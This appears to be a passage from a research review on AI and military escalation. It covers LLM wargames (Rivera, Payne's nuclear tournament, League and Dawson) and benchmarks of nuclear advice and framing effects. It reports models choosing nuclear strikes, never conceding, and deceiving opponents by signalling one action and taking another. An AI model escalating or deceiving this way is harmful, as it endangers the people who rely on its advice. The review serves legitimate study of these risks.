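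| False certainty about hostile intent | Inflaming | Describe the same ambiguous act with and without a confident machine estimate |
| Predictions that provoke the adversary | Inflaming on both sides | Give both teams in a wargame AI advisors and track whether their estimates rise without any plan to attack |
| Vivid generated scenarios | Inflaming if they show an enemy attack, calming if they show the cost of retaliation | Compare animations with plain text, and measure emotion and choices |
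| Deference to the machine | Toward whatever it recommends | Randomly assign advice for force or restraint and label it as human or AI |
| Weaker responsibility | Inflaming, unless leaders use the advice to excuse restraint | Vary whether participants must justify their decision publicly |
| Leaders ignore AI advice | None | Compare decisions with and without AI, including AI that only the staff use |

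## Simulated crises played by language models

The best-known evidence on AI and escalation comes from games in which language models make the decisions instead of advising someone. Researchers describe a crisis, tell a model which country it leads and let it choose moves, usually against another model. Comparing different games gives some idea of why a model leans toward force. The games can show whether it does so without an angry user prompting it, but not how its advice would affect an angry leader.

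### The first games

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which a single language model ran eight "nation agents". Each agent chose from 27 actions, which ranged from trade agreements and messages to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. The five models tested, all since replaced by newer systems, were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama-2 (Stanford HAI's policy brief on the study, *Escalation Risks LLMs Military and Diplomatic Contexts*).

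All five models escalated early in the game by a statistically significant amount, and some of the jumps were sudden and hard to predict. According to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, but most of the models occasionally chose a violent or nuclear action. The paper adds that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Repeating a simulation doesn't solve this problem, because a small number of runs can easily miss a rare choice. If a model chose a nuclear strike in one run out of 200, a set of 20 runs would include no strike about 90 percent of the time.

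Rivera's study had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a two-move wargame about a clash between the United States and China. The simulated and human teams agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest, though the differences varied by model. The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers told a model to write out a discussion among the players or simply state what the team would do. Payne later summarized this study as showing that models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly susceptible to how a scenario was framed.

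The models' discussions contained little real exchange between the players, and the models could not reproduce the effects of players' backgrounds and preferences. Both failings matter if a government wants to rehearse a cabinet meeting with a model. A real cabinet may restrain its president because one minister has seen a war and another openly disagrees with the president.

A third early exercise had the opposite result. In December 2023, George Mason University staged a Taiwan crisis set in 2026, in which an American destroyer breaks down in the Taiwan Strait and Chinese forces block the ships that try to help it. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) reports that two committees of American officials handled the crisis separately. People played one, GPT-4 played every member of the other, and a human team played China against both.

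The human committee escalated by threatening force, launching offensive cyber operations, imposing wide sanctions and sending escorts with ships through the strait. GPT-4 mostly chose high-level talks and defensive measures, though late in the game it responded to a Chinese buildup by signaling that it might escalate. China then attacked the outlying islands of Kinmen and Matsu in the game against GPT-4, but backed down in the game against the humans.

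This looks like the bargaining problem in which a government that seems soft invites larger demands. The humans had decided that they could not defend the islands, so their firmness was partly a bluff, and it worked. But this was one game with one model and no control group. The Americans who played China could also hear some of the human committee's conversations, so they may have responded more to the people they heard arguing than to the committee's moves.

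In the exercise, GPT-4 also proposed contingency plans for evacuation, humanitarian aid and countering propaganda that the human committee had not considered. In the debriefing, committee members said they would probably have considered these ideas, and often adopted them, if staff or an AI assistant had suggested them. But GPT-4 ignored some of the questions put to it, which would be a serious problem for a president who had to decide by morning.

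### A tournament of nuclear crises

The early games used models that are now several generations old and mostly gave them little opportunity to bluff or build a reputation. Payne designed his 2026 tournament to study bluffing and reputation. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each rival six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

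On each turn, a model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then chose a signal, which stated its intended action, and an actual action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at once, so neither could react to the other's action until the next turn. The models chose actions from a ladder of 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to an attack on cities. The researcher scored these from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions.

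The models could deceive each other by signaling one action and taking another. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time. At middle levels, between 200 and 500 on the ladder, its actions went further than its signals 70 percent of the time. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time overall, and went beyond them at both low and high levels of conflict. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, and when it departed from its signals, it more often did less than it had said.

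The table gives each model's average action on the ladder and its record against the other two models. Nine games had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit, and twelve had a deadline written into the scenario.

| Model | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline | Games won, no deadline | Games won, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
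| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Restraint did badly in games without a deadline, as it had at George Mason. GPT-5.2's opponents learned that they could escalate with little risk, and GPT-5.2 lost all of these games against other models. But the tournament's rules rewarded escalation more directly than any human adversary would.

### What the 95 percent counts

Payne's paper reports two results of 95 percent, each representing 20 of the 21 games. Axios cited one of them as the rate of nuclear use.

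| What happened | Games out of 21 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one side used nuclear signaling | 21 | 100% |
| Both sides used nuclear signaling | 20 | 95% |
| At least one side reached the level labeled "tactical use" | 20 | 95% |
| At least one side reached the level labeled "strategic threat" | 16 | 76% |

Reports have confused nuclear signaling, threats of nuclear strikes, and tactical nuclear use. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the 95 percent figure to signaling in its headline, to threats of nuclear strikes in its first sentence, and to tactical use in a quotation from the researcher. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, say that at least one side signaled in 95 percent of games, but this happened in every game. Tom's Hardware's *LLMs used tactical nuclear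 weapons in 95 percent of AI war games* matches the original study in applying the figure to tactical use.

Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives rates of about 75 percent for tactical nuclear use and about half for strategic nuclear threats. Those numbers may come from averaging the three models' rates, which gives 76 and 43 percent. These averages measure how often an individual player took each step, rather than how often it happened in a game.

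Even the correct figure overstates nuclear use, for reasons clear only from the paper's appendix. "Tactical use" covers every action scored at 450 or higher. A limited nuclear strike scores 450, but two higher options, at 850 and 950, are threats against cities in which no weapon is detonated. According to the appendix, a side made such a threat three times when nobody had yet used a nuclear weapon. If those threats came in three separate games and nobody used a nuclear weapon later in them, the share of games with actual use would fall to 17 of 21, or 81 percent. The tournament also included random accidents that pushed actions up the ladder and could turn the forward deployment of nuclear weapons, at 175, into a nuclear strike.

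The share of games that turn nuclear is also a poor measure of how readily a model chooses nuclear weapons on any one turn. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that even the most aggressive model chose options at 450 or above in at most 11 percent of its actions. If each action had a 10 percent chance of reaching that level, the chance of at least one doing so in a 15-turn game, which contains 30 actions, would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 percent. Real choices within a game are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that nearly every long game will count as nuclear even if 90 percent of the actions are not.

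The result is still disturbing. A human government that chose a nuclear strike on one turn in ten would not be cautious, and Payne's own summary, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), notes that the models showed little horror at the prospect. But the record is closer to a moderate risk taken many times than to the steady preference suggested by "models used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of crises."

### The concessions nobody made

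Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender. No model chose any of them in any game. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which accounted for 45 choices, or about 7 percent. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming. He suggests that training may make surrender harder to learn than escalation, or that the models treat every concession as a disaster for their reputation.

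The scoring offers a simpler explanation. After each turn, the side that had chosen the higher-scored action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two scores. If the opponent launched a major conventional attack (80), a player who returned to the starting line (0) faced a gap of 80. A player who made a small pullback (−25) faced a gap of 105 and lost more territory. The models did not see these numbers, but they saw the history of actions and results.

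In the basic bargaining model, both sides can gain from a settlement because both avoid the losses of fighting. The tournament offered no such shared gain. Combat wore down each side's forces, but the side with more territory won, and every gain for one was a loss for the other. A model could not propose a division of the land for its opponent to accept. It could only give up territory with no assurance of getting anything in return. Human players who wanted to win would also have learned to avoid those eight options, so the models' neglect of them is weak evidence of whether a model would advise a president to accept an apology and compensation.

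### Deadlines

GPT-5.2's highest action in a game had a median of 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. The second figure is the midpoint between the two threats against cities. The model reached 450 or higher in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. If the appearances were independent, chance would produce a difference this large about 0.3 percent of the time. The other two models barely changed. Testing GPT-5.2 only in scenarios without deadlines would have missed the shift, whatever its cause.

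This matters for AI advice because time is by definition limited in a crisis. The president with the sunken ship has until morning, and she will probably say so in her request.

Whether the deadlines themselves caused the change is less certain because, as Payne acknowledges, he did not vary them separately from the rest of the scenario. The games without deadlines concerned alliances and shifts in power, while in two of the four scenarios with deadlines, the country faced destruction. The wording of some deadline scenarios also strongly hinted that the models should use nuclear weapons. In one, the models read that "the side that hesitates faces total annihilation" and that success required decisive nuclear action. In another, they read that defeat would mean prison or execution for the leadership and that, despite the nuclear taboo, "all options must be considered."

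GPT-5.2's results suggest that both deadlines and stakes mattered. In the scenario about expiring mining permits, which had a deadline but no threat to the nation's existence, its highest actions were 450 and 725. Both exceeded its highest action in the alliance games and equaled or exceeded its highest in the power-transition games. In the scenario with the warning of annihilation, it reached 950 and 1,000. The appendix mentions early rounds of that scenario in which nobody enforced the deadline and GPT-5.2 held back. This would be good evidence that the deadline mattered, but the paper gives no count of those rounds, and they do not match its list of games.

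The rules of the deadline games also rewarded late escalation. Whoever held more territory at the end won, so a player who was behind on the last turn would lose if it held back, and the opponent would have no later turn in which to retaliate. Escalating was therefore the best available move. GPT-5.2 gave this reason explicitly in the mining game, writing that there was "no future turn to recover." Real crises rarely end on a known day with the survivors safe from retaliation, so an adviser that reasoned this way about a real deadline would be making a serious mistake. Tests of the advice models give would be needed to show whether they carry this habit over.

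### Accidents that only go up

Once a side reached the nuclear part of the ladder, each of its actions had a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident, which raised the action by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended. There were 46 accidents across 18 of the 21 games.

Accidents account for two of the three times that a side reached strategic nuclear war, the top of the ladder. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and several tactical strikes in the other, and accidents turned both into attacks on cities. Only Gemini chose such an attack deliberately. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that the paper describes GPT-5.2 as willing to go to the top and contrasts it with Claude, which never got there, even though neither model ever chose that option.

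Luck could explain much of the contrast. Claude reached exactly 850 ten times, and from there an accident of two or three steps would have led to strategic war. If all three sizes of accident were equally likely, the chance that at least one of those ten actions would end in strategic war was between 29 and 65 percent, depending on how often accidents happened.

How the models handled accidents is more informative about crisis behavior than how often the accidents caused wars. The game prompted the models to consider telling the other side that an escalation was unintended, but none did. Their opponents saw only the action and attributed it to aggression or bad character. Payne compares this to people's tendency to explain others' behavior by their intentions and overlook their circumstances.

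That comparison may be unfair to the models. About 105 of the roughly 650 actions in the tournament went well beyond what the player had announced, and even if these include all 46 accidents, most were deliberate. A player who assumed that such an action was deliberate would usually have been right, and an opponent who had meant to escalate could also have claimed an accident. In a real crisis, a government can check such a claim, for instance by asking whether the pilot had orders, but the tournament gave the models no way to do so. An advisor that simply accepted the more likely explanation would miss the minority of cases in which checking could prevent a war.

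### Models that found a way out

Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, expected to see the same escalation in their own game. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), they placed two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in a military crisis over a long-disputed border. The AI players set their own goals and described their moves freely. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without the demonstrations.

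In a third version, League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. The result was nuclear war.

They acknowledge that this proves little. They ran each version only a few times and do not name the model. Their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways, and they do not know which one mattered. The table sorts the games by those two differences.

| | Players set their own goals | The game assigns a goal |
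|---|---|---|
| Players describe their moves freely | No war in two versions (League and Dawson) | Nuclear use (League and Dawson) |
| Players choose from a fixed menu | Neither study tried this | "Tactical use" in 20 of 21 games (Payne) |

The upper row suggests that a fixed menu isn't necessary for nuclear escalation, since the assigned goal was enough to produce it without one. A menu may still add to the escalation. Of the 30 options in the tournament, 21 were escalatory and 10 were nuclear. The options included threatening the other side's cities but not inviting a third country to mediate. Filling the empty cell would show how much the menu contributes by itself. League and Dawson propose doing this with a few hundred runs of a single model, which would be cheap compared with almost any human wargame.

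### Texts, goals and temperament

Panda and Reddie, like Johnson, attribute the escalation to the models' training data. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve. Governments publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and voice their doubts in private, so those doubts never enter the training data. Writing about how to end a nuclear war after limited use, or how to live with defeat, is comparatively rare.

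This is plausible, and one of League and Dawson's side experiments gives it some support. When they had models play out the Napoleonic Wars, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The models were apparently repeating history instead of responding to the situation. If they do the same with nuclear crises, they will draw on a literature in which the crisis usually gets worse.

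But the training texts cannot be the whole explanation. In the border crisis, the same kind of model avoided war until its instructions changed, though its training texts presumably stayed the same. The two accounts are more compatible than the disagreement between them suggests. An order to win gives the model a reason to use force, and its training texts supply the method. A model trained on more texts about successful compromises might follow the same order by negotiating hard.

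Payne puts more weight on the models themselves, since they behaved so differently under the same rules. He suspects training on human feedback made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate until defeat looked certain, though he notes nobody outside OpenAI can verify this. It is hard to explain by rules or texts alone why, in the same alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini climbed to 850 within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 spent 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling.

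Other recent games also show effects of both kinds. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) describes a repeated game in which each side must decide whether to trust the other or attack first. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini all responded systematically when the researchers changed the game's structure, but some models were much more belligerent than others from the start. Early war remained common even in the versions of the game that changed the models' behavior.

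In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), eight models played out a dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more after text that primed them for coercion, and text about norms strongly reduced escalation. Most of the actions counted as escalation, such as economic pressure or harsher rhetoric, were mild compared with those in the nuclear tournament. The eight included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These have since been superseded, but they were successors to the models in the nuclear tournament, so sensitivity to wording persisted through one change of generation.

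Nuclear use also occurs in more realistic simulations. Leo Keay describes a set of simulations for RUSI in which a model received military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, and had to weigh escalation against restraint explicitly. Over hundreds of runs of a war between the United States and China, the first nuclear strike tended to come when a side was about to lose the conventional war in the region. The strikes were usually limited, and most wars ended in stalemate or bargaining. Keay reached similar conclusions from exercises with human players, which suggests that the model's behavior is realistic and that a real war could also turn nuclear.

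In these games, the assigned goal and the wording of the scenario appear to have the most influence on whether models escalate, though there are also large differences between models. This is more useful to someone installing an advisor than a general verdict that AI is hawkish. The president who asks for options that will make her neighbor "regret it" is assigning a goal, much as League and Dawson did when they told Red to settle the dispute on its terms, and she is doing so when she is least likely to choose the goal well.

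### Escalation without anger

The escalation in these games was not emotionally driven under the definition used here, because no leader's anger, fear or humiliation contributed to it. The games show that a model can produce a nuclear strike without such feelings, but they cannot show whether it would make an angry leader's decision worse than a calm leader's, because they included neither kind of leader.

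The models wrote a great deal that sounds like concern for status, citing the risks of looking weak, losing credibility and encouraging rivals elsewhere. Payne's prompts were full of the same concerns, although he describes much of this reasoning as spontaneous. One leader's profile listed prestige and personal legacy among his main concerns, and the other's described him as worried about appearing weak. In one scenario, the instructions for a declining power included the warning that backing down "triggers a cascade of challenges globally." Claude, playing that power, later echoed this wording when it explained that accepting its losses would "trigger cascade effects globally."

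The talk of status is still relevant, because a real advisor will also read briefs, and a humiliated government's briefs will discuss that humiliation. Running the same crisis with and without the sentences about prestige would show whether they change how far the models escalate. The tournament kept those sentences in every game. Each model played both leaders, which helps separate the model's habits from the role, but both leaders cared about their image.

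On the nineteenth turn of one game, GPT-5.2 chose several nuclear strikes and calmly described them as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets." This illustrates Renic's worry that unemotional analysis can make a bad war look sensible. A president who read that description might well feel calmer, even though the plan was for nuclear war.

Payne suggests that the models crossed the nuclear threshold so easily partly because they cannot feel the horror that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. This fits the idea that fear can restrain escalation, but the games can't confirm it, because a player that felt no horror would behave like one that knew it was in a game. Human players in wargames also know that nobody will die. The models in League and Dawson's first two versions stayed peaceful even though they had no feelings either.

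Each model also predicted its opponent's next action, which is the part of the tournament closest to an advisor's work. Claude's predictions were off by an average of 85 points on the ladder, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Gemini tended to overestimate its opponent's aggression, while GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate it. Underestimating is the more dangerous error for a government deciding how much to demand. The largest errors came when an opponent changed its behavior under a deadline. Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real one, but it still predicted restraint and lost on that turn to an attack on its cities.

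A model's choices when playing a leader are weaker evidence of how it would advise one. The profile given to a model playing the fictional Premier Beta describes the premier as dramatic, ambitious and fond of bravado, so a model that escalates may be portraying the character accurately. The same model might answer quite differently if a defense minister described the same crisis and asked what she should do.

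## Tests of the advice models give

In the simulated crises, models played leaders who had opponents, scores and sometimes deadlines. Researchers can remove these features by describing a single decision, asking what a state should do, and repeating the question many times with one sentence changed. If the recommendation changes when only the user's fear, anger or sense of loss changes, the user's emotion has affected the advice.

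### What models recommend before anyone adds pressure

In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, an early benchmark covering foreign policy in general, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 400 scenarios, each with two or three possible responses. In one scenario, a state has declared a border treaty void, and the model must recommend either accepting the old border or quickly sending troops to occupy the disputed area. Alibaba's Qwen2 72B, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did. Newer models have since replaced all of these models.

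In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) told eight newer models that each was an advisor on nuclear decisions. They gave the models 76 escalation scenarios with five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for Zhipu's GLM. Nearly all of these answers recommended only a threat. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

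These rates can't show that any model is hawkish, because the researchers had no answers from human advisors to compare them with. The fixed options also leave out much of what a good advisor might suggest, such as a private signal, a conditional offer or a request for more information. The president's list, for example, included a demand for an apology delivered through a third country, which would not have fit any of the five options. When the researchers let models answer "none of the above" on a sample of the escalation questions, the models did so in 12 of 64 responses.

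Advice also depended heavily on which country received it. In otherwise identical scenarios, models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of their answers when they advised North Korea and in under 10 percent when they advised the United States. Some of this variation may be sound because nuclear policies differ. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In the 2025 benchmark, models recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. Both patterns could be real, because the earlier benchmark scored acts such as blockades and attacks, while the later percentages count only nuclear threats and nuclear use.

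A president who asked a model the same question twice might get two different answers. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear option in some repetitions and a non-nuclear option in others. An angry user could keep asking until the model recommends what she wants. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, a user who asks five times has about a 67 percent chance of seeing that recommendation at least once.

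### When survival is at stake

The 2026 benchmark also tested the effect of pressure. In one version of each escalation scenario, the researchers added that the situation threatened the state's survival and that some people favored a strategic nuclear strike. A second version kept the threat to survival but mentioned a tactical strike instead. The table gives the percentage of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

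| Model | No added sentences | Survival and strategic strike | Survival and tactical strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.75 | 24.01 | 21.20 |
| GLM-4.7 | 20.85 | 24.95 | 22.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.82 | 17.01 | 15.47 |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.40 | 16.59 | 15.58 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 7.90 | 9.59 | 7.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.56 | 10.65 | 9.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.24 | 13.20 | 13.22 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.27 | 9.79 | 9.01 |

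The increase was statistically significant for DeepSeek, GLM and GPT-5.2 with the strategic strike, but only for DeepSeek with the tactical strike. The average across the eight models rose from 13.1 to 15.7 percent with the strategic strike. *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), a summary by Scale AI, which built the benchmark with CSIS, stresses that the country being advised mattered more than these phrases.

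The survival sentence never appeared alone, so its own effect is unknown. Both versions included it, but DeepSeek's rate was significantly higher when the suggested strike was strategic than when it was tactical, so at least part of the increase came from the suggestion of a strike.

This may also not be a framing effect, meaning a change in choice caused by wording alone. If analysts see a threat to the nation's existence, an advisor has some reason to change the advice. DeepSeek may have overreacted, or Gemini may have given a serious warning too little weight. The added sentences calmly report what other people think. They read more like a worried briefing than a message from a frightened user, and they contain no anger.

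### Losing ground

People tend to take more risks to avoid or recover a loss than to secure a gain, so a president who has just lost a ship may take more risks. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built prospect theory around this pattern in 1979. *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) tested whether five language models show it too.

Each crisis offered three options with the same average payoff. Negotiating guaranteed 0.5 points, matching the opponent's move gave a 50 percent chance of 1 point, and escalating gave a 25 percent chance of 2 points. One version of each crisis described the points as gains and the other as losses avoided. Each model answered each version 25 times.

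| Crisis | Version | Negotiate | Match | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maritime crisis | Loss | 24.2% | 75.0% | 0.8% |
| Maritime crisis | Gain | 54.6% | 45.4% | 0% |
| Border dispute | Loss | 25.2% | 74.8% | 0% |
| Border dispute | Gain | 67.5% | 32.5% | 0% |
| Trade route | Loss | 88.0% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Trade route | Gain | 82.1% | 17.9% | 0% |
| Border dispute, in French | Loss | 24.8% | 68.8% | 6.4% |
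| Border dispute, in French | Gain | 40.0% | 56.7% | 3.3% |

In the two military crises in English, loss wording moved many answers from negotiating to matching. Doing the arithmetic did little to prevent this. OpenAI's o3 correctly calculated in about 85 percent of its answers to the military scenarios that the options were equal, but it still took more risk in the loss versions.

The two versions may have differed in more than wording, though. In one answer to a loss version, o3 wrote that negotiating would reward "the current incursion" and invite more. In an answer to a gain version, it described negotiation as guaranteed progress. If the opponent had already made an incursion in the loss version but not in the gain version, matching had a deterrent purpose only in the loss version.

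Payne argues that the bias lies in the language, because GPT-4o and o3 were indifferent among the options every time he reduced the problem to symbols. That control is less convincing than it looks, because the o3 answers he prints are based on the assumption that value is proportional to points, which makes indifference the only correct answer.

Models chose to escalate in one of 720 valid English answers, which seems hard to reconcile with the nuclear tournament, where nearly every game passed the level labeled "tactical use." Claude Sonnet 4 took part in both, so differences between models can't fully explain the gap. The length of the games can't either, because at a rate of one in 720, only about 4 percent of 30-action games would include an escalation.

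The payoffs probably explain more of the difference between the two studies. In the 2025 study, escalating failed three times in four and had no higher average payoff, and o3's response noted that it also risked casualties and economic damage. In the tournament, the side that escalated further gained territory. The same five models did take risks when the task favored it. As coaches of a team that was losing with two minutes left, they chose the riskiest play 86 percent of the time.

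A preference for matching can also lead to escalation over many turns. Two governments that match each other exactly keep a conflict at the same level. But if each sees the other's last move as 10 percent stronger than it was (an invented figure), the conflict will be about 2.6 times as intense after ten moves. An advisor that never recommends escalation could still contribute to it this way, especially in a game like the tournament, where accidents only made actions stronger.

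### Models told to feel, and models made to feel

The earliest research on emotion in language models used simple instructions in prompts. *Framing the Game* (Robinson and Burden, 2025) describes a 2024 study in which Mozikov and colleagues added emotional labels to prompts for four classic strategic games. GPT-3.5 reacted much as people do, particularly in bargaining games. GPT-4 behaved more rationally, except when the label was anger.

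*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of inducing an emotion in a model. One is to tell the model in the prompt how it feels, and the other, called steering, is to add a pattern associated with the emotion to the model's internal activity while it works. Most of the published results come from Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

In one task, the model chose between a sure sum and a gamble, such as $5 for certain or a 10 percent chance of $100. With no emotion induced, it nearly always chose the option worth more on average. When the prompt induced fear, it almost never gambled, and when the prompt induced anger, it gambled even when the sure sum was worth more. Lerner and Keltner found that fear and anger push people in the same two directions. Anger also made the model recommend harsher punishment in made-up legal cases.

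Prompting a model with an emotion often had far larger effects than emotions have in people. Tak and colleagues suggest that the model reasoned from the emotion as a premise, in effect deciding that a frightened person would refuse. This is closer to following an instruction than to being affected by a mood. Steering produced smaller, more humanlike and less reliable changes.

Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, used steering on more than 20 small models. One game was a version of the dollar auction, in which the losing bidder also pays, so both bidders have a reason to keep raising. When the models reasoned before answering, emotion shifted their choices in this game by 17 to 45 percent of the possible range. But the shifts barely matched the direction expected from research on people, and for some models they went slightly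 the other way.

In the same study, steering a model in a random direction moved its choices about as far as steering it toward an emotion. For Qwen3-4B, the average shift across all the games was 24.5 percent of the range with random steering and 23.9 percent with emotion steering. The researchers also checked whether steered models would report the intended emotion, and models steered toward fear rarely did. The experiments show that small models' strategic choices are easy to disturb, but they are weak evidence that anger in particular makes a model escalate.

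In 18 of 23 models, choices shifted further when the model reasoned step by step. Tak and colleagues also found that reasoning could amplify an induced emotion. Lin and colleagues suggest that a longer chain of thought gives an early bias more chances to reinforce itself. They trained a simple program to flag emotional reasoning and had the model reconsider the flagged answers, but this reduced the shifts only slightly.

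An advisor might also react to the events themselves. *Outraged AI* (2025) studied a game in which a player who sees one person treat another unfairly can pay to punish the offender. According to its full title, models "prioritise emotion over cost" when they enforce fairness. A model advising a president is also a third party when it reads about a sunken ship and a comic song. If the finding carries over, its advice could lean toward punishment even when the request is calm.

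None of these experiments tested a model advising an angry person. They gave the emotion to the model itself, but a model advising an angry president could recognize her anger without adopting it. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) comes somewhat closer. In its method, a user asks the model for an imaginary story that conveys anger without naming it, and the story supplies the emotional context for a gambling task.

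Angry messages also tend to change more than the tone. For instance, they call the other side an enemy, and that label alone can affect a model's choices. Robinson and Burden gave models the same kind of dilemma in many different stories. GPT-4o cooperated with allies 72 percent of the time and with enemies 44 percent, although the payoffs had the same structure.

The missing experiment would take few resources. Researchers could write the facts of the sinking into a calm message and a furious one, and separately vary whether the user asks for options or for ways to make the neighbor "regret it." This would show whether anger affects advice through the message's tone or through the goal the user states. If models advised a strike in 15 percent of answers to the calm message, researchers would need about 900 independent answers to each version to detect a rise to 20 percent, compared with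 the roughly 380,000 answers collected for the nuclear benchmark.

### The language of the reasoning

Changing the language of a prompt can greatly affect a model's advice, even though the change has no emotional content. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a fictional state, Alpha, in the last round of a board game. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, a launch guaranteed victory, and the opponent could not retaliate. Touchent told each model that Alpha's leaders expected to win, and did not mention civilians or ethics. Each model answered 30 times in each language. The table covers the scenario in which Alpha was already winning and did not need to launch.

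| Model | Launches, English | Launches, Japanese | Launches, French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 53% | 13% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 97% | 100% |

Models that sometimes held back in English launched less often in Japanese, except Gemini Flash 3. French had no consistent effect. It stopped Claude Sonnet from launching but made Gemini Pro launch every time. In the 2025 study of losses, the French version of the border dispute also led to a few choices to escalate, while the English version led to none.

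Touchent then separated the language of the prompt from the language of the reasoning. Given an English prompt, Claude Sonnet launched 93 percent of the time when it had to write its analysis in English and 37 percent of the time when it had to write it in Japanese. The scenario text was in English both times, so translation errors in the prompt can't explain the difference.

The difference seems to lie in the content of the reasoning. Answers in Japanese often mentioned the people a strike would kill, though the prompt did not. In the winning scenario, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 English answers that used moral vocabulary and in 11 of the 17 that did not. The model wrote its reasoning and its decision together, so this can't prove that one caused the other. The president's message also uses moral language, but about her own dead sailors, and nobody has tested whether that would encourage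 restraint or escalation.

GPT-5.2's advice depended heavily on the task. As an advisor in the nuclear benchmark, it recommended nuclear use in less than 0.01 percent of its answers. In Touchent's game, also as an advisor, it recommended a launch at least 93 percent of the time. In that game, the model was under orders to win against an opponent that could not strike back, and the decision was presented as a move in a simulation. Giving a model the role of advisor therefore does not guarantee caution, and its advice in a test without retaliation is weak evidence of what it would recommend against a real nuclear rival.

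### An advisor with something to defend

Leaders often keep investing in a failing policy because they chose it, a habit psychologists call escalation of commitment. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tested OpenAI's o4-mini for this habit. The experiments concern company budgets, not war, but they separate the role of advisor from that of the person whose reputation is at stake.

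In the advisory version, a finance executive had put $10 million into one of two divisions and asked the model about investing another $20 million. When the division had done badly and the executive wanted to put more money into it, the model supported the plan in none of 500 trials. But it supported reinvestment in only 5.6 percent of trials when the division had done well, so it may have rejected the plan for reasons that had little to do with the division's poor performance. The result therefore may not show that the model resists flattering its user.

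In another version, the model played the executive. The prompt said that he had championed one division for more than 20 years, that his stock options depended on it, and that he was going through a divorce and paying for a child's college education. The model gave that division, which was failing, an average of 69 percent of a $50 million budget. The prompt changed several details at once, so nobody can tell which one mattered, and the stock options gave the executive a personal financial reason to favor the division.

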